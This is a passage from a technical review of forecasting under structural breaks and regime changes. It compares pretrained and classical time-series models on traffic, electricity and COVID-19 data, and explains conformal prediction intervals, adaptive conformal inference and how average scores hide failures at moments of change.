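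Some of these changes reflect how hard each period is to forecast. Every model's errors tend to be smaller off-peak because traffic is calmer. When Bishi and colleagues measured accuracy relative to a historical average, the rank correlation between distance and harm was near zero (0.02). The LargeST-SD weekends still showed the largest loss of skill. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only nine shifts.

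The proof above explains part of the result. If every reading rises by b, the distance is b, but an instance-normalised model's errors do not change. The proof cannot explain all of it, because distances calculated on the standardised windows did not rank the harm either. All these measures ignore the order of the readings, so a day's traffic played backwards would have a distance of zero from the original, although it would be very different to forecast.

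The weekend shift also changed which model was best. The table gives MAEs for LargeST-SD in vehicles per 15 minutes.

| Model | All days | Weekends |
|---|---|---|
| STAEformer, trained on this dataset | 18.44 | 16.17 |
| Graph WaveNet, trained on this dataset | 18.50 | 16.21 |
| DCRNN, trained on this dataset | 21.20 | 17.73 |
| Chronos-2, frozen | 21.70 | 26.14 |
| TimesFM 2.5, frozen | 22.20 | 23.82 |
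| Historical average | 27.93 | 21.57 |

The historical average was the worst of these models over all days, but it beat both pretrained models at weekends. On METR-LA it also beat Chronos-2 over all days, with an error of 4.19 against 4.65. The trained models were the most accurate on all three datasets. But they had an advantage because they also use data from neighbouring sensors, while the frozen models forecast each sensor separately.

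Chronos-2's error was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays, but only 2% higher on Sundays. A likely reason is the length of the input. At 15-minute intervals, 512 values cover 128 hours, so a forecast made at noon on Saturday uses data back to 4 a.m. on Monday, and the only weekend traffic in its input is from that morning. By Sunday, the input includes all of Saturday. Chronos-2 can accept 8,192 values, enough to cover 12 weekends, but Bishi and colleagues tested only shorter windows, of 48 and 24 hours. The 48-hour window changed weekend errors by about 3%, and the 24-hour window made them much worse.

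Other results also suggest that weekend errors depended mainly on whether the training data included weekends. Graph WaveNet had a weekend error of 24.67 after training only on weekdays, but 15.60 after training only on weekends. With the same amount of training data, the error was 15.35 after training on a random mixture of days and 29.27 after training on weekdays alone. Adding instance normalisation to Graph WaveNet narrowed the gap between its weekday and weekend errors, but its weekend error was still 27.85.

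Bishi and colleagues then tried test-time adaptation on Chronos-2. They added a small set of weights, initialized using weekday data, and updated them with one learning step on each input window, without using future values. The method cut the pinball loss by 13.1% on weekdays but raised it by 8.3% at weekends, when the MAE rose from 26.14 to 27.80.

A simpler repair, choosing a model for each type of day by its accuracy on validation data, worked better. It used Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average at weekends. The weekend error was 21.57 and the overall error was 20.46, better than either frozen model but worse than Graph WaveNet's 18.50. This method requires outcomes from each regime, and the forecaster must be able to identify the regime in advance. The calendar makes that possible for weekends, but not for a sudden structural break.

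The weekend result comes from one dataset and one area. Resampling the days gave an interval of 13% to 45% for the rise in Chronos-2's error. The interval for TimesFM 2.5 was −2% to 20%, which includes zero, so its apparent failure could be chance.

### Detecting a break from the input alone

A network with fixed parameters can still respond to a break if it was trained on series with breaks. In-context learning means that a model infers a rule from its input without changing its parameters. Most theory of in-context learning assumes that the whole input follows one rule. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) allows the rule to change once.

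In their setting, an outcome y depends linearly on inputs x, with one set of coefficients before the change and another after it. If the date of the change is unknown, the best forecast under squared error is a weighted average of forecasts, one for each candidate date k. Each forecast comes from a regression fitted to the data after k, and its weight is the probability, given the data, that the change happened at k. Adams and MacKay's change-point method, described earlier, combines forecasts for different run lengths in much the same way.

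Dudley and colleagues prove that for any required precision there is a transformer whose output stays within that distance of this average, as long as the data are bounded. Their construction works in four steps:

1. Attention calculates running averages of the products that a regression needs, such as x × y. A further layer multiplies these by the number of observations to get cumulative totals.
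2. For each candidate date, an attention head (a unit that calculates one set of attention weights) retrieves the total up to that date. Subtracting this from the latest total gives the total since the date.
3. Further layers calculate a regression forecast and a probability for each candidate date.
4. The last layer averages the forecasts using these probabilities.

If the values add up to 40 after 20 periods and 76 after 26, the last six add up to 36 and average 6. By subtracting the totals, the network can estimate the new mean without processing the old values again.

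The size of the network depends on the date information it receives, which Dudley and colleagues supply with the position of each observation.

| Information about the date | Candidate dates at time t | Attention heads needed in the construction |
|---|---|---|
| Exact date | 1 | A fixed number |
| Somewhere between L and U | U − L + 1 | One per candidate |
| None | t − 1 | Grows with the length of the input |

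When the date of the change is known, the network approximates the best forecast from data collected afterward. The theorem shows that suitable transformers exist, but not that ordinary training finds them or that Chronos-2 contains such a mechanism. It also doesn't rule out that a smaller network could do the same.

To see what training produces, Dudley and colleagues trained small transformers on simulated sequences of 30 observations, in which the rule changed at a random point between the 10th and the 20th. They then tested them on 5,000 sequences in which it changed at the 12th. Each transformer closely matched the ideal method for the information it had. Those not told the date in advance made errors almost ten times the normal size at the change, and needed several more observations to recover unless they were told about it immediately afterwards. The transformer that knew the date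 in advance avoided this spike, even though it had no data from the new rule yet. It was also more accurate before the change, because it did not have to allow for an early one.

Every training sequence changed between the 10th and 20th observations, so the model that was given no information about the date of the change could still learn this interval. It performed about as well as the model that was told the interval. The experiment therefore did not really test a completely unknown date.

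Dudley and colleagues then gave pretrained models the dates of real policy changes. For infectious diseases in Thailand between 1980 and 2021, they built episodes of 30 observations around a policy change and forecast the next three observations. The input to every version of the model included whether the policy was likely to raise or lower cases. Adding the distance to the date of the change cut the error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before it. The benefit faded as new data arrived. Forecasters often know a policy's date but may be less sure of the direction of its effect.

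Their financial test used the dates of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate announcements. The model forecast the next day's federal funds rate and S&P 500 level, although the abstract describes the task as volatility forecasting. For both series, the version that included the number of business days to the nearest announcement had the lowest error, but the text does not report how much lower it was. The errors are averages over all days, so they do not show whether forecasts improved around the announcements. The paper compares the model only with versions of itself, not with the naive forecast, which is the natural baseline for a share index.

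### Learning from new outcomes

A forecasting model can also learn from its errors after deployment. Retraining a pretrained forecaster each time new data arrive takes a lot of compute, and continual updating can make a neural network lose what it learned earlier. Most methods therefore leave the forecaster's parameters fixed and update something smaller.

Lee, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts*, combine a foundation model with a linear model that they refit regularly on new data. The final forecast is a weighted average of the two models' forecasts, with each model's weight proportional to e^(−η × L), where L is its total past loss and η controls how strongly the weights respond to that loss.

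These weights adapt slowly after a break if they use the full history of losses. Suppose the pretrained model's loss was 0.2 lower than the linear model's at each of 100 updates, and after a break the linear model's loss is 1 lower at each update. The pretrained model has a lead of 20, so the two weights become equal only after 20 more updates. If the weights use only the last five updates, the linear model gets the larger weight after the first update, because its gain of 1 exceeds the pretrained model's remaining lead of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. Lee and colleagues calculate a slow and a fast set of weights and combine them according to each set's past losses.

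The method improved the forecasts in all the experiments, which used several pretrained models and standard datasets. Weighting the linear and pretrained forecasts equally worked poorly, although equal weights do well in many economic comparisons. This is plausible because the linear model starts with little data and may at first be much worse than the pretrained one.

Another approach places small correction modules before and after a frozen forecaster. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, compare methods of this kind and argue for updating the modules only from forecasts whose whole horizon has passed, which creates a long delay. The most common batch in their experiments contained 97 successive forecasts, so with hourly data and a 96-hour horizon, the outcomes for the whole batch are available 192 hours, or eight days,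 after the first forecast. With a 720-hour horizon, they take 34 days.

Some methods reduce the delay by learning from the first few outcomes of a forecast before the rest arrive. Wang and colleagues found this was often no better than including those outcomes in the input of the next forecast. They also warn against scoring a model on outcomes already used to update it, because this makes the forecasts look better than they would be in real use.

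Adaptation usually helped under their stricter rule, but often only a little. Their own method, which adjusts the strength of different cycles in the input and output, cut PatchTST's squared error on ETTh1, an hourly energy dataset, by 2% for 96-step forecasts and 0.2% for 720-step forecasts. For 336-step forecasts of exchange rates, it cut the error by 11%. These forecasters were trained on each dataset, not pretrained on many others, and the test periods were not chosen to contain known breaks.

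Delayed feedback can make a correction harmful. Suppose a daily series jumps by 4 on day 1 and stays there, so a seven-day forecast made on day 0 is 4 too low every day. Its full error is known on day 7, when a correction module learns to add 4. By then the forecaster's input contains a week of data at the new level. If its own forecasts have already risen by 4, the corrected ones are 4 too high, and the full error of the first corrected forecast isn't known until day 14. Smaller updates would reduce the overshoot but also slow the correction.

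Some methods learn from inputs alone, so they don't have to wait for the true values. *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (2026) warns that errors can build up if the updates are aggressive, or if the model treats its own unstable predictions as correct answers. Smaller updates and averaging past parameters reduce this risk. The traffic test shows that an update rule learned in one regime can also make forecasts worse in the next.

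### When classical methods catch up

In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Jerome and Simon (2026) asked how much training data a classical method needs to match a pretrained forecaster. They made 8,100 runs on 30 datasets, with 2% to 100% of the available training data. The pretrained models were versions of Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama. The classical methods were the seasonal naive forecast, exponential smoothing, ARIMA (a family of models that includes autoregressions in levels or differences) and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

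| Result | Datasets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model ahead at every training size | 16 | Electricity use, road traffic, pedestrian counts |
| Classical method ahead with at most 5% of the data | 6 | Exchange rates, US economic data, weather |
| Classical method ahead only with 20–100% of the data | 8 | Tourism, hospital data, COVID-19 deaths |

On two of the last eight datasets, the pretrained model was ahead again when the classical methods had all the data, so it won on 18 of the 30 datasets at that training size.

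The six series on which classical methods won early were mostly smooth and persistent, which makes the naive forecast hard to beat. Even with all the data, the best pretrained model had about 7–8% more error than the naive forecast on exchange rates and than exponential smoothing on US economic data.

Fine-tuning, or training a pretrained model further on the new series, rarely helped. Jerome and Simon used a version that trains only a small set of added weights. Accuracy improved by more than 5% on three datasets and fell by more than 5% on eleven. Error rose most, by 52%, on a short weekly series. This resembles the problem with short estimation windows.

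For series with fewer than 700 training values and some seasonality, Jerome and Simon recommend starting with a pretrained model without fine-tuning. That choice needs checking as data accumulate. On one set of monthly series, the pretrained model's scaled error was 2.06, compared with 0.60 for ARIMA at full training size.

The study provides limited evidence about structural breaks. It did not score the periods after breaks separately, and it reduced collections of many series to one average, which smooths out breaks that affect only a few of them. At every training size, the pretrained models received the history before each forecast, up to their input limits, while ARIMA and exponential smoothing estimated their parameters from at most the latest 200 training values. The study also did not include Chronos-2 or TimesFM or tune the classical methods.

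Pretrained models may also have an advantage on public benchmarks because their training data can include the test data. Bishi and colleagues note that PEMS-BAY and LargeST appear in the public data used to train Moirai. The training data for Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 is not public, so outsiders cannot check it for benchmark data.

Jerome and Simon tried to predict the winning method from features such as a series' length and seasonality, but were right for only 40% of the datasets. Always choosing the most common result would have been right for 53%. They therefore recommend a short trial on 5–10% of the data for series their rule doesn't cover. A trial during a stable period would not show which method recovers fastest from a break.

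## Can prediction intervals stay reliable through a break?

Most methods set the width of a prediction interval from past errors. Just after a break, nearly all of those errors come from the old process, so the interval is too narrow. In the earlier worked example, where the mean of an autoregression moved from 2 to 6, the model's 90% intervals contained only about 36% of outcomes just after the break. A forecaster who cannot yet correct the forecast could still publish a wider interval.

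Australia's electricity market moved to five-minute settlement on 1 October 2021. In *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, Li (2026) set a 90% interval for the daily price in New South Wales using errors from before the change, and kept its width fixed. The interval contained the actual price on 51.5% of the next 400 days. That period includes the June 2022 energy crisis, when the operator suspended the market, so the new settlement rule probably explains only part of the shortfall.

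### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the past errors of any forecaster, including a pretrained one, into an interval. For 90% coverage it takes four steps:

1. Forecast past periods that played no part in fitting the model, and record the absolute errors.
2. Rank the m errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the error whose rank is 0.9 × (m + 1), rounded up.
4. Publish the next forecast plus or minus this error.

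With 99 past errors, the half-width of a 90% interval is the 90th smallest absolute error. If the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, it has a 90% chance of being no larger than that. This guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, and it holds even if the model is poor.

The argument works only if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of past and future errors is equally probable. Independent errors from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable. A break violates this condition because the large errors then all come at the end.

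Suppose that after a break every new error is larger than all 99 old ones, and the forecaster adds each new error to the list. The first 11 outcomes after the break all fall outside their intervals. The half-width then comes from the new errors, but after 99 of them coverage is still only 81%. If she keeps only the latest 99 errors, coverage reaches 80% after 50 new errors and 90% after 99.

### Adaptive conformal inference

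Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the interval after every outcome. Their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), replaces the fixed 10% with a working level a(t) and uses the 1 − a(t) quantile of past errors as the half-width:

a(t + 1) = a(t) + g × (target − miss(t))

The target is the intended miss rate, here 0.1, and miss(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The step size g sets how fast the level a(t) moves. With g = 0.05, a miss lowers a(t) by 0.045 and widens the next interval, while a hit raises a(t) by 0.005 and narrows it slightly. The table starts with a(t) at 0.1 and, for simplicity, keeps the same 99 past errors throughout.

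| Forecast | a(t) | Half-width | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90th smallest error | Miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 95th smallest | Miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | Largest | Miss |
| 4 | −0.035 | Unbounded | Hit |

After three misses in a row, the interval would have to cover more than 100% of past errors, so it becomes unbounded and the next outcome cannot fall outside it. Nine hits then bring a(t) back to 0.010, where the interval is finite again.

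Gibbs and Candès used a much smaller step, 0.005, because larger steps made the level fluctuate more. They tested ACI on the daily volatility of 12 American shares. With a fixed level, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell far below 90% in the 2008 financial crisis, while ACI's coverage stayed close to 90%. But they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, and 20 misses in a row would lower the average over a window by less than four points. The result also depended on dividing each error by the forecast volatility, because ACI's coverage swung much more widely without this scaling.

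### What the long-run guarantee allows

ACI's miss rate approaches the target whatever the data do. The proof uses the limits on a(t). Below zero the interval is unbounded, so the next outcome is a hit and the level rises. Above one the interval is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −g and 1 + g. Adding up the updates over T forecasts gives:

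a(T + 1) = a(1) + g × (target × T − number of misses)

Since a(T + 1) has limits, the number of misses does too, and dividing by g × T gives the bound:

|miss rate − target| ≤ (max(a(1), 1 − a(1)) + g) / (g × T)

For a(1) = 0.1 and g = 0.05, the right-hand side is 19/T. The table compares this step size with the one Gibbs and Candès used.

| | g = 0.05 | g = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap over 100 forecasts | 19 points | No limit |
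| Largest gap over 500 forecasts | 3.8 points | 36.2 points |
| Misses in a row that take a(t) from 0.1 to below zero | 3 | 23 |

The bound covers errors in both directions, but the same argument gives a tighter limit on misses from intervals that are too narrow. Starting from a(t) = 0.1, ACI can produce at most three more misses than the target rate implies if g = 0.05, and at most 21 more if g = 0.005. With the smaller step and daily data, every interval could fail for the first three weeks after a break without violating the guarantee. The limit is higher if a long calm period has raised a(t) before the break. Starting from 0.3, ACI reaches an unbounded interval only after seven misses in a row, even with the larger step.

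A method can also meet its target miss rate without producing any useful intervals. In the example with 99 fixed errors, suppose the new errors are all larger than the old ones. The method then repeats a cycle of nine unbounded intervals and one that is too narrow, which gives a miss rate of exactly 10%. Adding the new errors to the list ends this cycle. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, make the general point that intervals containing no information about the data can still meet the long-run target.

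Enforcing the long-run rate can also make intervals worse when nothing has changed. If each interval has exactly a 90% chance of covering its outcome, the number of misses over 10,000 independent forecasts typically differs from 1,000 by about 30. ACI with g = 0.05 never lets the count differ by more than 19, so it must sometimes widen or narrow an interval that was already correct. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove that any method must perform worse on stable data if it forces the gap between the miss rate and its target to shrink faster than 1/√T. With a looser constraint, a method can do as well on stable data as ordinary conformal prediction, up to a constant factor. Reducing ACI's step size over time is one way to loosen the constraint, but smaller steps also slow the response to a late break.

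### Methods that choose their own response

Several successors remove the need to choose one step size in advance:

- AgACI runs versions of ACI with different step sizes and combines their intervals.
- DtACI, or dynamically tuned ACI, shifts weight between step sizes according to their recent performance. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès bound its error over short periods without having to know the size of the shift.
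- SAOCP combines versions that started at different dates, so some of them have only recent experience.
- Conformal PID borrows from industrial controllers. It adjusts the half-width for the latest miss and for the accumulated excess of misses, and adds a forecast of the next error's size.

*Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares some of these methods with a new one that combines 343 PID controllers. In one simulation of 6,000 observations, the typical error size jumped a third of the way through the series and dropped back two thirds of the way through. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

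| Method | Overall coverage | Lowest coverage in any 500 forecasts | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| DtACI | 90.3% | 86.1% | 4.53 |
| AgACI | 90.1% | 84.8% | 4.44 |
| Conformal PID | 90.0% | 88.8% | 4.26 |
| Combined PID controllers | 89.9% | 87.3% | 4.17 |

Overall coverage was nearly the same across methods, but it dipped for all of them after the upward jump. The combined controllers gave narrower intervals than a single PID controller, but their coverage dipped further. When nothing changed, DtACI and AgACI had the narrowest intervals, so the best method depends on whether a break occurs.

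### Which past errors to use

Choosing which past errors to use involves the same trade-off as choosing an estimation window. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* gives more weight to past errors that are recent, or that come from similar conditions or the same estimated regime, and then applies an ACI-style correction. In a comparison of seven methods on 48 economic and financial series, its coverage stayed closest to the stated level, including during the inflation surge of 2021–23, and was 80.7% on its worst series. SAOCP produced the narrowest intervals, but its coverage was below the stated level on 20 series and only 75.0% on its worst. The new method's elaborate weighting explained only a small part of its reliability, so the added complexity is hard to justify.

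A forecaster who knows when a break may occur can discard all earlier errors on that date and start again. Li compared this restart with ACI and its successors by estimating how far, on average, the next interval's coverage was from 90%. The table gives this gap in percentage points for three cases: a simulated mean shift of five standard deviations, a reform of the Texas electricity market in December 2025, and 38 interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, after which the methods forecast changes in the ten-year Treasury yield.

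| Method | Simulated shift, 50th forecast | Texas reform, 50th day | Fed decisions, 10th day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 3.5 | 9.1 | 12.8 |
| ACI | 8.1 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| DtACI | 8.1 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| AgACI | 5.2 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Conformal PID | 6.3 | 19.4 | 7.7 |
| SAOCP | 8.0 | 34.1 | 7.2 |

Restarting worked best after the large simulated shift. After the Fed's decisions, most of which changed little, it was the worst method because it repeatedly threw away useful errors. Even after a perfectly timed restart, coverage based on 50 independent errors from the new process differs from 90% by about 3.4 points on average, purely by chance. With ten errors, the difference is about 7 points. Quarterly data take more than 12 years to supply 50 errors. Li proves that no method can shrink this gap at a faster rate in the worst case, even if it knows when the breaks occur.

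In the Australian market, a good overall miss rate did not mean that the intervals were reliable. AgACI's miss rate over the 400 days after the change was within 1.2 points of the target. But when Li compared each of its half-widths with the errors in the rest of that period, coverage differed from 90% by 36 points on average, and AgACI was the best method by this measure. Prices kept changing during those 400 days, so the comparison partly penalises the methods for later shifts they could not have known about.

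If the dates of the breaks are unknown, the forecaster has to detect them. Liang and colleagues propose a method that tests the errors for drift and discards the older ones when it finds a change. They prove that the method's total gap in coverage is close to the smallest achievable if the observations are independent, but in most economic series they are not.

Another approach recalculates the old errors instead of discarding them. A model makes large errors while it relearns a relation after a break, and keeping these errors after it has recovered makes the intervals too wide. Jun and Ohn (2025), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, refit the model after each observation and recompute all the errors in its window. In a simulation of 1,000 observations whose coefficients changed after the 250th, ACI with recomputed errors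 had 90.5% coverage and an average width of 2.89. With the same regression model but the original errors, it had 95.5% coverage and a width of 4.13. On the share price of the insurer AIG around the 2008 crisis, coverage dropped sharply and recovered slowly for the methods that kept their original errors, but stayed nearly constant with recomputed errors. The shortcut that makes the recomputation practical works only for some kinds of regression, and the results depend heavily on the window length, which the user has to choose.

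### Separate corrections for each regime

When regimes recur, a single correction lags behind each change. For electricity demand, ACI narrows its intervals during the quiet night, so they are too narrow when the busier, less predictable day begins. *Adaptive Regime-Switching Forecasts with Distribution-Free Uncertainty* (2025) notes that calibration typically fails when regimes change, and combines ACI with a forecasting model that estimates the current regime.

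*Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (Sun and Yu, 2025) keeps a separate list of errors and a separate level a(t) for each regime. When the day regime returns, the method resumes with the correction it had reached the day before. The table compares the method with ACI at a 90% target.

| Data | ACI coverage | ACI width | Separate regimes: coverage | Separate regimes: width |
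|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 90.0% | 27.8 | 92.4% | 7.9 |
| Electricity demand | 89.8% | 45.7 | 91.2% | 139.8 |
| Honeybee movements | 86.3% | 4.8 | 92.6% | 0.8 |

The method gave much narrower intervals for traffic and bees but intervals three times as wide for electricity. The tests were short, with 300 forecasts or fewer, and the widths varied greatly between series. In simulations, giving the method the wrong regime half the time hardly changed its coverage but made its intervals slightly wider. Sun and Yu acknowledge that the method needs enough observations from each regime, so it offers little help when a structural break creates a regime that has never occurred.

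### Width cannot repair the wrong shape

Most of these methods adjust only the width of an interval around the forecast. In the example where the mean moved from 2 to 6, the old model's forecasts are 2 too low on average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a conformal method eventually restores 90% coverage by widening the interval to 3.28 on each side, twice the 1.64 it needed before the break. Most outcomes then lie in the upper half of the interval. Adding the average of the last four errors to the forecast recentres the interval, which then needs only 1.84 on each side for the same coverage.

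Moving the centre of an interval does not help when the outcome will be either high or low. Suppose that traffic on a road at 5 p.m. is equally likely to flow freely at about 60 miles per hour or to crawl at about 20, with a standard deviation of 4 in each case. The average, 40, is the forecast with the smallest expected squared error, but an interval from 30 to 50 would contain the actual speed less than 1% of the time. To reach 90% coverage, a conformal method would have to widen the interval to about 15 to 65. That interval has the right coverage, but it still includes the speeds between 30 and 50, which almost never occur. Knowing the true 5% and 95% quantiles would not help, because they give the same range.

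Two separate ranges, 13 to 27 and 53 to 67, would also give 90% coverage with about half the total width. From these, a driver could see that the road will be either clear or jammed. Sun and Yu's method can produce this kind of forecast. It makes one interval per regime, then includes the intervals of the most likely regimes in the forecast, adding regimes until their combined probability reaches 90%. If the model gives congestion a 50% chance, the forecast contains both ranges.

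If the chance of congestion is only 8%, the method publishes the free-flow range alone. Coverage is then about 83%, because that range contains 90% of the outcomes in a regime that occurs 92% of the time. The correction widens the free-flow range because of the extra misses, even though those misses are at speeds around 20 miles per hour.

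## Why do average scores hide failures at moments of change?

Forecasters usually judge a model by its average error over a test period. Breaks and regime switches are rare, so they contribute little to that average even when the model handles them badly.

Suppose conditions are calm in 95% of periods and changing in the other 5%. Model A has an MAE of 2 in calm periods and 10 in changing ones. Its overall MAE is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.4, so a fivefold increase in error during changing periods raises the average by only 0.4 from the calm-period value of 2. Model B has an MAE of 2.2 in calm periods and 6.5 in changing ones, for an overall MAE of 2.415. Model A ranks first, although Model B's errors are about a third smaller when conditions change.

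Average coverage can hide the same failures. Suppose 90% intervals contain 92% of outcomes in calm periods and 55% in changing ones. If changing periods make up 5% of the data, overall coverage is still about 90%.

Squaring errors gives rare large misses more weight. If every error had the average size for its regime, Model A's average squared error would be 8.8 and Model B's 6.7, which reverses the ranking. But a single average still doesn't show when the errors occurred.

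*TS-Fault* (2026) ranks 21 models on clean data and on data with faults. When the faults affected only the recorded values, the ranking hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.95. When a regime switch coincided with missing data, the correlation was 0.03, so accuracy on clean data did not predict which models would do better. The median increase in error ranged from 9% for an LSTM, an older type of neural network, to 87,000% for TimesFM. The test doesn't separate the effect of the switch from that of the missing data.

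### Traffic speeds in transitions

In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) scored three pretrained forecasters separately in each traffic regime. Chronos-T5, Chronos-Bolt and Moirai forecast speeds up to an hour ahead from 14 hours of history, with no further training. The paper used METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, the two sets of speed readings from the traffic test described earlier.

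The regime depends on the speeds recorded every five minutes during the period being forecast:

- Free flow: every speed is above 55 miles per hour.
- Congestion: every speed is below 25.
- Transition: everything else.

The thresholds come from a standard American highway engineering manual. The transition group includes roads where traffic is breaking down or recovering, but also roads where traffic moves steadily at 40 miles per hour.

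The next table gives the MAE one hour ahead, in miles per hour. The historical lookup is a baseline with no forecasting model. It finds past times when the same sensor recorded a speed similar to the current one, then draws 100 values from the speeds recorded an hour later.

| Method | METR-LA, overall | METR-LA, transitions | PEMS-BAY, overall | PEMS-BAY, transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-T5 | 5.77 | 9.83 | 3.07 | 11.04 |
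| Chronos-Bolt | 6.20 | 9.99 | 3.04 | 11.11 |
| Moirai | 5.84 | 9.72 | 3.09 | 11.33 |
| Historical lookup | 12.90 | 9.47 | 3.11 | 11.05 |

On PEMS-BAY the average error is 3, but the error during transitions is 11. The lookup did about as well as the pretrained models during transitions, so the difficulty of predicting them probably explains much of this error. If traffic on a road is equally likely to be moving at 18 or 65 miles per hour an hour from now, every forecast between those speeds has the same expected absolute error, 23.5 miles per hour.

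Speed readings from individual sensors on congestion-prone roads peak near 18 and 65 miles per hour, with few between 30 and 40. Pooling all the sensors removes the second peak. Individual sensors show two peaks because traffic on a road close to capacity either keeps flowing or breaks down once a bottleneck forms. Wang and colleagues describe a stretch of road at 6:45 a.m. that will take either 4 or 16 minutes to drive. The models' prediction intervals, however, were centred between the two peaks.

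This evidence for two peaks is indirect, because a sensor can record both speeds over a month even if the next hour's speed is predictable. Data from the road downstream might help predict which speed comes next, but each model received data from only one sensor at a time.

An accurate point forecast may be impossible in a transition, but a good interval can still show the uncertainty. The models' intervals often did not. The researchers tried four corrections:

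- A single width correction, which applies adaptive conformal inference, the method described in the previous section, to all regimes together.
- A separate width correction for each regime.
- A mixture, which replaces some of the model's 100 sampled forecasts with draws from the historical lookup. The more likely a regime switch is, the more samples it replaces.
- The mixture followed by the single width correction.

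The table gives the percentage of transition outcomes inside the 90% intervals, one hour ahead.

| Data and model | No correction | Single width | Width per regime | Mixture | Mixture and width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA, Chronos-T5 | 68.2 | 71.3 | 70.7 | 78.3 | 81.9 |
| METR-LA, Chronos-Bolt | 68.6 | 69.7 | 70.2 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| METR-LA, Moirai | 80.3 | 80.9 | 81.6 | 84.1 | 84.5 |
| PEMS-BAY, Chronos-T5 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 67.9 | 76.7 | 77.2 |
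| PEMS-BAY, Chronos-Bolt | 54.9 | 56.1 | 57.5 | 71.2 | 73.6 |
| PEMS-BAY, Moirai | 71.6 | 72.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 74.9 |

The single width correction added at most 3.1 points, while the mixture added between 2.6 and 16.3. A 90% interval built from 100 samples leaves out the five lowest and the five highest, so if only three samples are at congested speeds, the interval excludes congestion. Adding ten more congested samples extends it down to about 15 miles per hour.

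The results only partly support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the problem is the shape of the forecast and that extra width cannot solve it. A wide enough interval would contain both peaks, but there was little to make the single correction widen its intervals, because coverage in free flow was already close to 90%. The mixture also made the intervals 50–80% wider. The paper reports only MAE and coverage, which do not penalise width, so it is unclear whether the mixture would score better on a measure that does, such as the pinball loss. The historical lookup alone reached about 82% coverage on both datasets, higher than most of the corrected models.

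The study is also small. Each run used 50 test windows and 30 sensors, drawn from the 50 most often congested in each dataset. The readings date from 2012 and 2017. The results are therefore weak evidence about typical roads or current traffic.

### COVID-19 cases in the United States

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from universities, companies and government bodies, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a combined forecast, or ensemble. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues) evaluated about 9.7 million of the forecasts, from 24 teams, made between August 2020 and December 2021 for one to four weeks ahead. About 9.4 million were for counties, 280,000 for states and territories, and 5,000 for the whole country, although the abstract calls them state-level forecasts.

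The researchers divided each state's epidemic into phases using the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Cases rise when it is above 1 and fall when it is below 1.

| Phase | Definition |
|---|---|
| Increasing | At least a 90% probability that the number is above 1 |
| Decreasing | At least a 90% probability that it is below 1 |
| Peak | Weeks between an increasing and a decreasing phase |
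| Nadir | Weeks between a decreasing and an increasing phase |

Fewer than half of outcomes fell within the 95% intervals of COVID-19 case forecasts during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the ensemble's forecasts for the following week had coverage below 50%. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, the outcomes for most places fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

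The baseline was the naive forecast, with intervals based on past changes. Lopez and colleagues used the weighted interval score, which combines the width of several intervals with a penalty for outcomes outside them. Only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline for states, and 11 of 22 for the country as a whole, although according to the abstract most forecasts beat it. A forecast of no change is bound to be wrong in a growing epidemic, yet the baseline beat most teams in the increasing and decreasing phases because its intervals were wider.

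The teams generally forecast too few cases while the epidemic grew and too many while it shrank, much as a model with an outdated mean would. Forecasts of a clear rise were most common for weeks that turned out to be peaks. Death forecasts did better, probably because reported cases give early warning of deaths, while case forecasters had no equally reliable early signal.

An average can also give too much weight to the moments of change. The weighted interval score grows with the number of cases, so the penalty for missing by 20% is a hundred times as large at a million cases as at 10,000. The researchers therefore adjusted for the number of cases before comparing phases.

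Even good scores in every phase can mislead if the teams forecast different waves. LNQ-ens1 was the best model by most measures, and its coverage was close to 95% in all four phases. But its team stopped submitting in June 2021, so its score includes neither Delta nor Omicron. The ensemble also beat the baseline in every phase, with both waves included in its score.

### Many forecast origins and a simple baseline

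A test with a single forecast origin measures a model's performance at one moment. Most tests of pretrained models use many series but split each one only once into past and future, according to *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025). If the series all cover the same dates, even a thousand of them may contain no break, or may all contain the same one.

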